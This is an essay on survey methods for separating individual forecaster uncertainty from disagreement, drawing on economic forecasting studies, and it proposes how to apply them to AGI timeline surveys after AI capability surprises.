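Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to inflation between 1% and 2%, 50% to inflation between 2% and 3%, and 30% to inflation between 3% and 4%. Placing each bin's probability at its midpoint gives a mean of 2.6% and a standard deviation of 0.70 percentage points. Spreading it evenly across the bin gives the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.76 points, because the spread within bins adds the bin width squared, divided by 12, to the variance. With the even spread, her interquartile range runs from 2.1% to about 3.2%. Some economists instead fit a smooth curve, such as a normal distribution, to the bins.

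The width of the bins can affect measured uncertainty more than the method used to calculate it. The US survey used one-point bins for inflation until 1981, two-point bins for the next decade and one-point bins again from 1992. If probability is assumed to be spread evenly within each bin, a forecaster who puts all her probability in one bin has a standard deviation of 0.29 points when the bin is one point wide and 0.58 when it is two. The switch to wider bins in 1981 would therefore have doubled her measured uncertainty even if her views had not changed.

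Rich and Tracy (2006), in *The Relationship between Expected Inflation, Disagreement, and Uncertainty*, merged the narrow bins into two-point bins, which made the years comparable. With these coarser bins, almost half of their 4,227 responses used no more than two bins, too few to determine a normal curve.

The outermost bins have no outer limit, which can distort measured uncertainty when forecasts move toward them. In early 2009, the lowest bin for euro-area growth was −1% or less. Many forecasters expected a deeper contraction than that, and on average the panel put more than 60% of its probability in this bin. Measured uncertainty fell during a severe global recession, while disagreement among the point forecasts jumped. The ECB added ten lower bins for the next survey, and Rich and colleagues excluded the affected forecasts from their analysis.

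Any spread calculated from such answers depends on where the analyst sets the limit of the open bin. Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to growth below −1%, 30% to growth between −1% and −0.5%, and 10% to growth between −0.5% and 0%. Using midpoints, her standard deviation is 0.45 points if the open bin ends at −2% and 1.17 points if it ends at −5%. AI timelines also have an open bin, for arrival after the last year on the questionnaire or never, and many forecasters put substantial probability there.

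Rounding usually makes forecasters look more certain than they are, because small probabilities in the tails tend to become zero. A forecaster who assigns probabilities of 3%, 22%, 50%, 22% and 3% to five one-point bins might report 0%, 20%, 60%, 20% and 0%. Her standard deviation, calculated from bin midpoints, would drop from 0.82 to 0.63 points. When forecasters give years, rounding also hides small revisions. Someone whose estimate moves from 2043 to 2038 may answer 2040 both times.

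Many AI surveys ask for the years by which the forecaster sees a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of arrival, rather than for probabilities in bins. Suppose a forecaster in 2026 answers 2034, 2042 and 2058. Her interquartile range is 24 years, with no further assumptions, but an analyst has to choose a curve to calculate a standard deviation. A normal distribution has an interquartile range of about 1.35 standard deviations, which gives 18 years. But a normal curve centred on 2042 with that spread puts nearly a fifth of its probability before 2026. Her answers correspond to waits of 8, 16 and 32 years, so a curve that is normal in the logarithm of the wait fits them exactly, and its standard deviation is 37 years. The interquartile range is the safer measure because the same three answers can give a standard deviation of 18 or 37 years, depending on a tail that the forecaster never described.

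### Whether disagreement can stand in for uncertainty

Most economic surveys collect only point forecasts, so researchers have often used disagreement as a proxy for uncertainty. They assume that when forecasts differ widely, each forecaster is also unsure.

*Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction* by Zarnowitz and Lambros (1992, first published as an article in 1987) tested whether disagreement among forecasters is a good proxy for their uncertainty. It used the 80 people who had answered at least 12 of the 51 US surveys between 1968 and 1981. For inflation, the standard deviation of each forecaster's own probability distribution averaged 0.84 points, while the standard deviation across point forecasts was 0.54. Uncertainty barely changed from year to year, and disagreement varied nearly three times as much. Using disagreement as a proxy therefore understated uncertainty and exaggerated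 its changes.

Disagreement and uncertainty tended to rise together, but a one-point increase in disagreement went with an increase of only about 0.2 points in uncertainty. Zarnowitz and Lambros suggest that the link was weak partly because being wrong alone is worse for a forecaster than being wrong along with others. When uncertainty is high, forecasters therefore have more reason to find out what others expect and stay close to them, so their point forecasts may bunch together when they are least sure.

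Later studies had longer records. In 2003 Paolo Giordani and Paul Söderlind fitted normal curves to individual US forecasters' probability distributions and found correlations of 0.46 to 0.68 between disagreement and uncertainty, which they took as support for using disagreement as a proxy. Rich and Tracy objected that normal curves fit such coarse answers poorly, and that Giordani and Söderlind had calculated disagreement from the fitted curves instead of the point forecasts that other researchers use.

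Rich and Tracy measured uncertainty in two ways. One subtracted the variance of the point forecasts from the pooled variance. The other used entropy, which measures how widely probability is scattered over the bins:

$$H = \sum_k p_k \log\frac{1}{p_k}$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability in bin $k$. Entropy is zero if one bin holds all the probability and highest if every bin holds the same amount. Rich and Tracy measured uncertainty by the entropy of each person's density, and disagreement by the entropy of the panel's point forecasts sorted into the same bins. The correlation between uncertainty and disagreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.40 with variances and from 0.34 to 0.82 with entropy.

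Both sets of figures probably contain some bias. When researchers calculate uncertainty as the remainder after subtracting disagreement, any error that overstates disagreement also understates uncertainty, which pushes the correlation down. In one ECB survey in 2003, a single forecaster predicted inflation of −1% while everyone else predicted between 1.25% and 2.5%, which caused measured disagreement to rise sharply and measured uncertainty to fall.

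Entropy can mislead in the opposite direction. If every forecast is close to 3%, nearly all the point forecasts and probabilities fall in the 2% to 4% bin, and both entropies are low. If every forecast moves to about 4%, the forecasts straddle two bins and both entropies rise, even though the forecasters are no less certain and no further apart. The true relationship in the US data may lie between the two sets of figures.

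Rich and Tracy (2010) reached a firmer conclusion in the published version, *The Relationships among Expected Inflation, Disagreement, and Uncertainty*, where they found little evidence that disagreement was a useful proxy for uncertainty.

The European data support the same conclusion. Rich and colleagues used both variances and interquartile ranges, for inflation and growth at two horizons each, which gave eight correlations between disagreement and uncertainty. All eight were positive for the whole period, but disagreement explained at best about a fifth of the variation in uncertainty. For the years before mid-2007, six of the eight were negative. *The measurement and behavior of uncertainty* (Abel, Rich and colleagues, 2016), the later journal version, extended the period to 2013 and added unemployment. It measured uncertainty from individual densities and again concluded that disagreement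 was an unreliable proxy.

| Study | Forecasts | Measure of spread | Correlation of uncertainty with disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zarnowitz and Lambros | US inflation, 1968–81 | Standard deviation | −0.28 to 0.53 at single horizons, 0.53 for all together |
| Zarnowitz and Lambros | US output in current dollars, 1968–81 | Standard deviation | −0.24 to 0.76 at single horizons, 0.71 for all together |
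| Rich and Tracy, working paper | US inflation, 1968–2003 | Variance | 0.11 to 0.40 |
| Rich and Tracy, working paper | US inflation, 1968–2003 | Entropy | 0.34 to 0.82 |
| Rich and colleagues | Euro-area inflation and growth, 1999–2011 | Standard deviation and interquartile range | 0.13 to 0.46 |
| Rich and colleagues | The same, up to mid-2007 | Standard deviation and interquartile range | −0.53 to 0.24 |

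The single-horizon figures from Zarnowitz and Lambros rest on only 10 to 13 observations each, so they would be expected to vary widely. Liberty Street Economics (2015), the New York Fed's research blog, concludes from the US, ECB and Bank of England surveys that disagreement is "a poor proxy for uncertainty".

### The part of uncertainty that forecasters share

In 2010 Kajal Lahiri and Xuguang Sheng offered an explanation of when the proxy should work. They split each forecaster's error into two parts. If $A$ is the outcome and $F_i$ is the forecast of person $i$, then

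$$A - F_i = \lambda + \varepsilon_i$$

The common shock $\lambda$ is the same for everyone, such as an oil embargo that nobody foresaw. The individual error $\varepsilon_i$ comes from that person's own data and judgement. If the two parts are independent and average zero, the expected squared error of a typical forecaster is the variance of the common shock plus the average variance of the individual errors. The common shock can't make forecasts differ from one another, so in a large panel the variance across forecasts comes entirely from the individual errors. This gives

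$$\text{uncertainty} = \text{disagreement} + \sigma_\lambda^2$$

where all three terms are variances and $\sigma_\lambda^2$ is the variance that forecasters expect from common shocks.

Suppose individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and in a calm period common shocks do too. Uncertainty, measured as variance, is then 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and disagreement makes up half of it. If a financial crisis raises the standard deviation of common shocks to 2 points, uncertainty rises to 4.25, but disagreement is still 0.25, or 6% of the total. Disagreement is therefore least reliable as a proxy for uncertainty in turbulent periods, when the uncertainty that all forecasters share grows. It is also less reliable at longer horizons, because more common shocks can occur before the outcome.

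This formula, from Lahiri and Sheng, counts disagreement as part of individual uncertainty, whereas the identity for pooled variance adds the two together. They are compatible because the identity is true by arithmetic, while the formula is a model that assumes forecasters know how large their errors tend to be and that their differences are independent mistakes.

Real panels don't always satisfy those assumptions. Under the formula, disagreement can never exceed uncertainty, but in the data from Zarnowitz and Lambros, the earliest forecasts of output growth had an average standard deviation of 1.14 points for disagreement and 0.98 for uncertainty. Either the forecasters were too confident or they had lasting differences of opinion that none of them counted as a source of error. The formula fits AI experts even less well, since their disagreement is about as large as their individual uncertainty,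 which would leave almost no uncertainty to come from shocks that surprise everyone.

Studies also differ on how turbulence affects the link between disagreement and uncertainty. Lahiri and Sheng found that the two moved together in the US survey when volatility was low. But Rich and colleagues found mostly negative correlations in Europe's calm years before 2007. In Bank of England data, Gianna Boero, Jeremy Smith and Kenneth Wallis found a weak correlation that became strongly positive when they added data from the financial crisis.

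These results conflict less than they seem to, because a correlation measures whether two series move together, while the formula gives the part of uncertainty that disagreement leaves out. In the example above, suppose the crisis also raises the standard deviation of individual errors from 0.5 to 0.7. Disagreement and uncertainty both rise, so their correlation across the whole period is strongly positive, even though disagreement falls from half of total uncertainty to 11%. *Disagreement among Forecasters in G7 Countries* (Dovern, Fritsche and Slacalek, 2009) finds that disagreement does tend to rise in bad times, by about 40% for real variables such as GDP. In calm years neither series moves much, so the correlation may be mostly noise.

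Rich and Tracy (2018) raise a different objection in *A Closer Look at the Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement*, which follows individual ECB forecasters instead of panel averages. The link between a forecaster's uncertainty and how far her forecast was from the others' was negligible in both calm and volatile periods. Uncertainty varied mainly between forecasters, some of whom persistently gave wider distributions than others, while disagreement varied mainly over time.

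Part of the dispute is about whether uncertainty means how unsure forecasters feel or how large their errors tend to be. Lahiri and Sheng recommend statistical models that estimate uncertainty from the size of recent forecast errors. Rich and colleagues compared stated uncertainty with the size of the errors that followed and found no relationship. Forecasters can be badly wrong in a year when they felt sure, as many were in 2008. To tell whether a capability surprise made forecasters feel less sure, researchers need density forecasts. They also need a record of outcomes to judge whether forecasters should have been less sure all along.

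### When the members of a panel change

If some forecasters habitually give wide distributions, a survey's average uncertainty depends on who answers. Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2011) warn in *Assessing the temporal variation of macroeconomic forecasts by a panel of changing composition* that changes in who responds make the usual comparison of a survey's averages over time unreliable.

Suppose five people forecast when AGI will arrive and answer 2030, 2035, 2045, 2060 and 2080. A year later, the people who answered 2030 and 2080 don't reply, the other three repeat their earlier answers, and two newcomers answer 2040 and 2050.

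| | First survey | Second survey | The three who answered twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 2030, 2035, 2045, 2060, 2080 | 2035, 2040, 2045, 2050, 2060 | 2035, 2045, 2060 both times |
| Median | 2045 | 2045 | 2045 both times |
| Interquartile range | 25 years | 10 years | No change |
| Standard deviation | 18 years | 9 years | No change |

Measured disagreement fell by half or more between the two surveys, even though no forecaster changed their mind. An analyst could not detect this from the median, which is 2045 in both surveys. If an AI system had won a mathematics medal between them, the analyst could easily have concluded that the medal brought the forecasters' views closer together.

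Engelberg and colleagues recommend following each forecaster separately or, if an analyst still wants an average, taking it over a group whose members stay the same. This removes the false convergence in the example, but the people who keep answering may not be typical. For instance, forecasters whose predicted dates have just passed without AGI might be especially likely to stop replying, and analysts could then learn little from the remaining group about how such people react.

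Including occasional respondents doesn't always change the results much. When Zarnowitz and Lambros repeated their calculations with all 192 respondents instead of the 80 regulars, average uncertainty about inflation stayed at 0.84 points, and disagreement rose slightly, from 0.54 to 0.59 points. But analysts can only check this by comparing the two groups, which requires identifying the same person from one survey to the next.

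### Fixed dates and fixed horizons

Even with the same people, spreads change as the date they are forecasting comes closer. The US density questions have a fixed date. From the last quarter of one year to the third quarter of the next, respondents forecast inflation for the same calendar year. The horizon shrinks over four surveys and then jumps back to its full length for a new year. Zarnowitz and Lambros give the average spreads, in percentage points, for surveys from 1968 to 1981:

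| Quarters until the end of the target year | Uncertainty about inflation | Disagreement about inflation | Uncertainty about output growth | Disagreement about output growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4½ | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 1.14 |
| 3½ | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 2½ | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| 1½ | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.81 | 0.39 |

Disagreement fell by half for inflation and by two-thirds for output. This required no special news, because by the third quarter every forecaster has seen the official figures for the first half of the year and can differ only about the rest. Uncertainty fell by less than a fifth. Some of that stability may come from how Zarnowitz and Lambros cleaned the data, since they removed 116 answers that put all the probability in a single bin, which were the most confident answers.

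Uncertainty and disagreement both fall as the year goes on, which also creates a false link between them. Zarnowitz and Lambros found that one extra point of disagreement about inflation went with 0.18 extra points of uncertainty, but only 0.13 after they allowed for the forecast horizon.

The ECB avoids the problem by using fixed horizons. Its early 2010 survey asked about inflation from December 2009 to December 2010 and over the following twelve months. Each later survey moved both periods forward by a quarter, so forecasters always looked the same distance ahead, and economists can compare consecutive surveys directly.

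*Why do forecasters disagree?* (Patton and Timmermann, 2010) looks for the sources of disagreement by comparing forecasts at different horizons. Disagreement was greatest at long horizons, where differences in information should matter little because private information is of little use. Forecasters who were above or below the rest also tended to stay there. Patton and Timmermann conclude that forecasters start from different prior beliefs or use different models. Differences were largest in recessions, and the paper suggests that forecasters rely more on their priors at those times. For AI timelines, where the horizon is often decades, this suggests that giving everyone the same information would leave much of the disagreement in place.

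### An event with no known date

The inflation rate for 2027 will be known soon after the year ends, so inflation forecasters get closer to the answer as time passes. The same may not be true of people forecasting when AGI will arrive, because the date itself is what they are trying to predict and it isn't scheduled.

The forecaster described earlier had quartiles of 2034, 2042 and 2058 in 2026. If 2034 comes without AGI and she has learned nothing else, she must drop the quarter of her probability before that year and rescale the rest. With the log-normal curve that fits her answers, her new quartiles are about 2040, 2048 and 2066. Her median has moved six years later, and her interquartile range has grown from 24 to 26 years. Although eight years have passed, her median wait has fallen only from 16 years to 14, so she is a good deal less certain relative to that wait.

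A group's forecasts can also converge without any capability surprise, simply because time passes and AGI has not arrived. Suppose a colleague expected every wait to be three times as long, so that his median in 2026 was 2074. By 2034 he has had to rule out only the 4% probability he had placed on AGI arriving by then, and his median moves to about 2077. The gap between the two medians has narrowed from 32 years to 28, because the forecaster with the earlier median had placed more probability on those years and had to revise more.

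Analysts can turn AI timelines into fixed-date questions, such as the chance of AGI by the end of 2030. If everyone accepts the same definition of AGI, disagreement on that question has to vanish by early 2031, even if AGI has not arrived and people's estimates of when it will arrive still differ by decades. A fixed-horizon question, such as the chance of AGI within the next ten years, avoids this deadline and lets analysts compare surveys from different years without correcting for a shrinking horizon.

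Economists have little experience with horizons as long as those in AI timelines. Binder, McElroy and Sheng, in *Term Structure of Uncertainty*, measure the uncertainty of ECB forecasters at horizons from one to five years, and economists can eventually check even the five-year forecasts against actual inflation. AI forecasters can check their predictions of benchmark scores or revenue the same way, but nobody can score a forecast of the year AGI will arrive until it arrives or the forecast has plainly failed.

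## What economic shocks do to forecasters, and how to run the same test on AI timelines

Economists have surveyed forecasters through oil shocks, terrorist attacks, natural disasters and a pandemic. Their data show how fast forecasters revise their predictions after a surprise, and how their uncertainty and disagreement change in the meantime. The theories described so far mostly assume that everyone sees the same evidence at once and takes it in fully. Forecasters in these surveys often see evidence at different times and don't take it in fully, and delay alone can change how much they appear to disagree.

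### Late updates and partial updates

In a model of sticky information, which the economists Gregory Mankiw and Ricardo Reis proposed in 2002, following the news is costly, so only some forecasters update in each period. Those who update learn everything relevant, and the others keep their old forecasts. Suppose a surprise would shift each person's forecast by $\Delta$ years once she updated, and a share $p$ of the panel has updated so far. If those people are a random part of the panel, then

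$$D^2 = D_0^2 + p(1-p)\,\Delta^2$$

where $D_0$ and $D$ are the standard deviations of the central estimates before and after the surprise. The extra term is largest when half the panel has updated, and it vanishes once everyone has. A surprise therefore raises disagreement for a while even if everyone would interpret it in the same way.

In a model of noisy information, everyone updates in every period, but each person has only an imprecise reading of the truth and moves only part of the way toward it. If each person moves a fraction $G$ of the way toward her own reading, and the readings have a standard deviation of $\sigma_\omega$, then

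$$D^2 = (1-G)^2 D_0^2 + G^2\sigma_\omega^2$$

The size of the surprise doesn't appear in this formula. Partial updating moves forecasts closer together, differing readings spread them apart again, and in a settled panel the two effects balance.

The table shows the effects of a surprise that would eventually bring every forecaster's date forward by 20 years. In the sticky model, half of the forecasters with old forecasts update each quarter. In the noisy model, every forecaster moves their date half of the remaining distance each quarter. Disagreement starts at 15 years in both models.

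| Quarters after the surprise | Shift in the average date, either model | Disagreement, sticky information | Disagreement, noisy information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 15.0 years | 15.0 years |
| 1 | 10 years earlier | 18.0 years | 15.0 years |
| 2 | 15 years earlier | 17.3 years | 15.0 years |
| 3 | 17.5 years earlier | 16.4 years | 15.0 years |
| 4 | 18.8 years earlier | 15.8 years | 15.0 years |

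The average date moves exactly the same way in both models, so an analyst needs data on disagreement to tell them apart. The difference in disagreement is also small unless the surprise is very large. If the surprise shifted dates by 10 years instead of 20, sticky information would raise disagreement only from 15 years to 15.8. The people who update first may also not be a random part of the panel. If the forecasters who follow the news most closely are those who already expected AGI soon, they will move first and increase disagreement further.

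Coibion and Gorodnichenko ran this test on inflation forecasts in *What Can Survey Forecasts Tell Us About Informational Rigidities?* (2008, final version 2012). They identified structural shocks, which are unexpected changes with a specific economic cause, such as a jump in oil prices. They then tracked forecasters' average error and disagreement over the following quarters. The average error shrank only gradually, as both the sticky-information and noisy-information models predict. The sticky-information model also predicts a rise in disagreement, which they did not find, so the results favour the noisy-information model.

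Other data are evidence against a literal version of sticky information, at least for professionals. *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2020) reports that in an average quarter only 2% of forecasters left their forecast of US GDP unchanged. The share was 23% for the Federal Reserve's interest rate, where rounding probably hides some small revisions. The sticky model may suit AI timelines better, because few people are paid to revise a forecast of AGI every quarter, and many publish one and leave it unchanged for a year or more.

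### Why averages can under-react while individuals overreact

Both models imply that the average forecast moves too slowly, and a simple regression can measure how slowly. Let $F_t$ be the panel's average forecast at time $t$ of some outcome $x$, and let $E_t$ be the forecast a fully informed person would make. Under sticky information, a share $\lambda$ of people keep their old forecasts each period, so

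$$F_t = (1-\lambda)E_t + \lambda F_{t-1}$$

The average forecast has moved by $(1-\lambda)(E_t - F_{t-1})$ and still has $\lambda(E_t - F_{t-1})$ to go. The remaining distance is therefore $\lambda/(1-\lambda)$ times the revision. Since the outcome differs from $E_t$ only because of later news that nobody could predict,

$$x - F_t = c + \beta\,(F_t - F_{t-1}) + \text{error}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}$$

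The constant $c$ should be zero. If everyone had full information, $\beta$ would be zero too, so past revisions would not help predict errors. Noisy information gives the same equation, with $G$ in place of $1-\lambda$.

*Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process* (Coibion and Gorodnichenko, 2010) estimated this regression on US professional forecasts of inflation from 1969 to 2010. It found $\beta = 1.23$ (standard error 0.50), which implies $\lambda \approx 0.55$. In the sticky model, that means forecasters update every six to seven months on average. If an AI panel were equally slow, a surprise that should bring its average date forward by ten years would move it by 4.5 years after one quarter and a total of 7 years after two quarters.

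A forecaster who dislikes changing her forecast in public would produce the same pattern. Coibion and Gorodnichenko show that if she weighs accuracy against the embarrassment of a large revision, $\beta$ measures how much she minds revising. They doubt that this explains their results, because consumers' answers and expectations inferred from financial markets show similar slowness, and neither involves a reputation to protect. People who publish AI timelines under their own names do have reputations to protect, so the explanation may apply to them.

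The average forecast can react too slowly to news even when individual forecasters overreact. Bordalo and colleagues ran the regression on 22 series of forecasts from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters and a survey of about 40 large financial institutions, once with average forecasts and once with individuals' own errors and revisions. For averages, the coefficient was positive in 17 series, a sign of under-reaction. For individuals, it was negative in 14, which means that people who raised their forecasts tended to raise them too far. The table gives five of the series.

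| Forecast | Coefficient for the average | Coefficient for individuals |
|---|---|---|
| GDP in current dollars | 0.56 | −0.22 |
| Industrial production | 0.71 | −0.16 |
| State and local government spending | 0.63 | −0.43 |
| Unemployment | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| Ten-year government bond yield | −0.02 | −0.19 |

The coefficients for individual forecasters and for the average forecast can have opposite signs because each forecaster reacts only to her own information. Suppose each has a private signal reliable enough to justify moving her forecast 40% of the way toward it. If she overreacts by half, the average amount Bordalo and colleagues estimate, she moves 60% of the way. A third of her revision is excess, so her coefficient is −0.33. Across the panel, errors in the private signals cancel out, so the average signal is right and the average forecast should move all the way to it. It moves only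 60% of the way, leaving 40% to go, so its coefficient is 40/60, or 0.67.

This explanation depends on forecasters having private information. But they can all see a published AI result, and if they all interpreted it the same way and overreacted, the average forecast would also move too far. Differences in interpretation can act as private signals, but only if they cancel out across the panel.

Economists still dispute whether individuals overreact to new information. Random mistakes in recording forecasts can produce a negative coefficient even without overreaction, because a number recorded too high makes the revision look larger and the later error more negative. Bordalo and colleagues checked for this by comparing errors at one horizon with revisions at another, and still found overreaction. But Fuhrer found significant under-reaction in individual answers from US and European professionals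 and from US consumers.

Analysts can run the regression on forecasts of benchmark scores or revenue, but forecasts of AGI have no outcome yet and so no errors. They can use revisions alone instead. Subtracting the equation for $F_{t-1}$ from the one for $F_t$ gives

$$F_t - F_{t-1} = \lambda\,(F_{t-1} - F_{t-2}) + (1-\lambda)(E_t - E_{t-1})$$

A fully informed forecast changes only in response to news, so the last term is unpredictable. If the average revision predicts the next one, its coefficient estimates $\lambda$. The forecast should be a probability, such as the chance of AGI by 2035, because a median date drifts later as years pass without AGI, even when there is no news.

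### Shocks that everyone notices

Coibion and Gorodnichenko found that forecasters became substantially quicker to update a few quarters into US recessions, then gradually slowed again. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, professional forecasters in the US and elsewhere revised their forecasts with little delay. A shock that fills the news gives even inattentive forecasters a reason to update, and they do so at the same time.

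That weakens the prediction that sticky information raises disagreement. If a dramatic surprise led 90% of the panel in the table to update in the first quarter, disagreement would rise from 15 years to only 16.2. If the surprise were equally important but quieter, and only half of the panel noticed it, disagreement would rise to 18 years.

Natural disasters make good test cases because forecasters can't predict most of them and economic policy doesn't cause them. Baker, McElroy and Sheng (2017), in *Expectation Formation Following Large Unexpected Shocks*, a draft of an article published in 2020, matched individual economic forecasts with sizable disasters in 54 countries. Forecasters differed persistently in how often they issued or revised a forecast, and the average forecast became much less sluggish after a disaster. Attentive forecasters, who revised often, tended to move away from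 the previous consensus, while inattentive ones tended to move toward it.

Baker and colleagues explain this with two effects. Disasters prompt inattentive people to update their outdated forecasts, which brings them closer to everyone else's. Attentive people were already up to date, so for them the disaster mainly adds uncertainty about what comes next. Total disagreement can rise or fall, depending on how many people of each kind are in the panel. The same AI result could therefore move disagreement in opposite directions in a panel of AI specialists and a survey of the general public.

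Attention can also fade while the shock's effects continue. *Household Belief Formation in Uncertain Times* reports that US households' beliefs about inflation became much less rigid when the Covid-19 pandemic began and more rigid afterwards. It attributes the initial change partly to lockdowns, which gave people more time to gather information, and partly to economic volatility, which made their old information less useful. Beliefs probably became more rigid later because new information had become harder to interpret.

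*Imperfect Macroeconomic Expectations* (Angeletos, Huo and Sastry, 2020) finds that expectations under-react to economy-wide shocks at first but overshoot later. A survey a month after an AI surprise could therefore find that forecasts had moved too little, and one a year later that they had moved too much.

### Inflation beliefs in the pandemic

*How Economic Crises Affect Inflation Beliefs* (Armantier, Koşar and colleagues, 2020) is the best model for an AI study because it measures individual uncertainty and disagreement separately, before and after a sudden shock. It uses a monthly Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey of about 1,300 heads of household, who each take part for up to twelve months. Respondents assign a probability to each of ten ranges of future inflation, from −12% or less to 12% or more.

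Armantier and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each answer. They measured each person's uncertainty by the interquartile range of that person's curve, and disagreement by the interquartile range of the curves' means. They then estimated how far each measure had moved from its 2019 level, adjusting for the time of year. The table shows the estimates in percentage points.

| Period in 2020 | Average expected inflation, one year ahead | Uncertainty, one year ahead | Disagreement, one year ahead | Uncertainty, three years ahead | Disagreement, three years ahead |
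|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January to 10 March | −0.11 | −0.06 | −0.26 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 11 to 26 March | 0.33 | 1.02 | 2.51 | 0.80 | 1.46 |
| 27 March to 15 May | 0.42 | 1.32 | 2.47 | 0.94 | 1.01 |
| 16 May to 30 June | 0.66 | 1.19 | 2.21 | 0.75 | 1.14 |
| 1 July to 31 August | 0.61 | 1.16 | 1.90 | 0.92 | 0.81 |

Uncertainty and disagreement rose as soon as the World Health Organization declared a pandemic on 11 March. The change in average expected inflation was too small to distinguish from chance until late March, so anyone following only the average would have missed most of the reaction.

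The average expectation hardly moved because some people's expectations rose while others' fell. Between the end of February and the end of March, the share of respondents who expected prices to fall over the next year rose from less than 10% to more than 20%, and the share who expected inflation above 4% rose from 22% to almost 45%. Both views were reasonable, since the pandemic reduced demand and also disrupted supply. Over the summer, the share expecting prices to fall returned to its earlier level, but the share expecting high inflation did not, so the average eventually rose.

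These answers also matched what people did with their money. When the government sent out stimulus payments, respondents whose uncertainty had risen by one percentage point more than others' saved 1.6 to 1.8 percentage points more of the payment. A change in expected inflation had no clear effect on how much they saved. So the widths of the stated ranges seem to reflect real doubt, not just careless answers.

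The evidence for a change in uncertainty is stronger than the evidence for a change in disagreement. Armantier and colleagues estimated how each person's uncertainty changed, using person fixed effects to remove lasting differences between respondents. They also controlled for how many times each person had taken the survey, since answers change with practice. They could not do the same for disagreement, because it is a property of the whole group. They found no change in respondents' observable characteristics, but a change in who answered could still have contributed to the change in disagreement.

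Although the survey has over 53,000 responses, they cover only one pandemic, so they show how people reacted to a single shock. The pandemic gave people information but also disrupted their incomes and daily lives, whereas an AI result mostly gives information.

### Two equations for AI timelines

The same approach can work for AI if a panel regularly gives timelines and also forecasts specific results before they are known. Each resolved forecast, such as one about a benchmark score at the end of a year, is an event $e$. Events should include results that were close to the forecast, because these are the comparison group for surprising results.

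For individual uncertainty, the equation is

$$\ln W_{i,e,h} - \ln W_{i,e,0} = \alpha_{i,h} + \beta_h\,|S_e| + \gamma_h\,S_e + u_{i,e,h}$$

and for disagreement it is

$$\ln D_{e,h} - \ln D_{e,0} = a_h + b_h\,|S_e| + c_h\,S_e + v_{e,h}$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $i$ is a person, and $h$ is the number of months after the event, for example 1, 3, 6 or 12. The value 0 stands for the last survey before the event.
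- $W_{i,e,h}$ is the width of person $i$'s own interquartile range for the arrival of AGI, in years.
- $D_{e,h}$ is the interquartile range of people's median years, calculated only from those who answered both at 0 and at $h$.
- $S_e$ is the standardised surprise: the result minus the panel's earlier median forecast, divided by a typical member's standard deviation. It is positive when AI did better than forecast, and $|S_e|$ is its size regardless of direction.
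- $\alpha_{i,h}$ is the person fixed effect, the usual change in person $i$'s log width over $h$ months. $a_h$ is the usual change in log disagreement.
- $\beta_h$ and $b_h$ measure the effect of the surprise's size, and $\gamma_h$ and $c_h$ the effect of its direction.
- $u_{i,e,h}$ and $v_{e,h}$ are whatever the equations leave unexplained.

Because the equations use logarithms, their coefficients give proportional changes. Suppose $\beta_3 = 0.10$ and $\gamma_3 = -0.05$. Three months after a result two standard deviations better than forecast, the log width has risen by 0.10 × 2 − 0.05 × 2 = 0.10, so ranges are about 11% wider. After a result two standard deviations worse than forecast, it has risen by 0.10 × 2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.30, so ranges are about 35% wider. Analysts estimate both equations separately for each $h$ to see whether an effect grows, fades or reverses over time.

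The disagreement equation has one observation per event, so it can't include person fixed effects. Analysts therefore have to use the same forecasters before and after each event to avoid mistaking changes in who responds for changes in disagreement. To repeat the comparison from the disaster study, they can also measure how far each person moves from the panel's old median, and compare people who revise often with people who rarely do.

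If panel members give their own ranges for the benchmark result, analysts can calculate each person's surprise as $S_{i,e} = (y_e - m_{i,e})/s_{i,e}$, where $y_e$ is the result of event $e$ and $m_{i,e}$ and $s_{i,e}$ are the centre and spread of person $i$'s forecast. They can then add a separate constant for each event to the uncertainty equation to account for everything that affected the whole panel at the time, such as other news. The coefficients then come from comparing people who were surprised to different degrees by the same result.

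This version can make $\beta_h$ too high. A person who hurriedly gave ranges that were too narrow will seem very surprised, because her $s_{i,e}$ is small. If she takes more care next time, her AGI range will widen whatever the result was. Taking $s_{i,e}$ from an earlier survey than the one that supplies $W_{i,e,0}$ reduces this problem.

### Threats to the test

A large panel doesn't make up for a small number of events. If 300 people answer after each event and the unexplained parts of their answers have a correlation of just 0.1, they carry about as much information as 10 independent people. Standard errors must allow for correlation among all answers about the same event. Analysts can also reassign the surprises among the events at random and see how often they get a result at least as strong. Four events allow only 24 ways to match surprises to changes, so even a perfect match would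 occur by chance one time in 24.

Important releases also overlap. In the summer of 2025, AI systems won gold medals in mathematics only weeks before OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed some forecasters. A survey taken before the medals and again in September would capture the reaction to both. It is more honest to treat all the results between two surveys as one event, with a separate surprise for each result, than to credit the change to the most famous result. The problem grows with longer horizons, because a twelve-month window will contain many later results. Adding their surprises to the equation helps only if the panel had forecast those results too.

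Leaks and anticipation usually make effects look too small. Suppose a forecaster's range is 20 years wide, a rumour widens it to 22, and the announcement widens it to 24. If the last survey before the event came after the rumour, the measured increase is 9% instead of 20%. With frequent surveys, analysts can take both the baseline and the benchmark forecast from before the rumour. They can also check whether forecasts moved before the event. Armantier and colleagues did this for the weeks up to 10 March 2020 and found that uncertainty had not yet changed.

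The definition of AGI can change between surveys because organisers reword the question or because respondents change what they mean by the term. Organisers who reword the question should randomly assign respondents in the same survey to the old or new wording. The difference between the two groups then measures the effect of the rewording. Changes in what respondents mean are harder to deal with. After AI wins a mathematics medal, for example, someone may decide that AGI must also be able to run a laboratory. Her forecast date for AGI may then stay the same even though she now expects every specific ability sooner. Asking about a few concrete abilities alongside AGI can reveal this.

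When timelines shorten, people's ranges can narrow in years without narrowing relative to the expected wait. Analysts should therefore re-estimate the uncertainty equation with $\ln(W/T)$ in place of $\ln W$, where $T$ is the person's median wait at the time of each survey. For disagreement, they can replace $D$ with the interquartile range of people's log waits.

### Which results would support which mechanism

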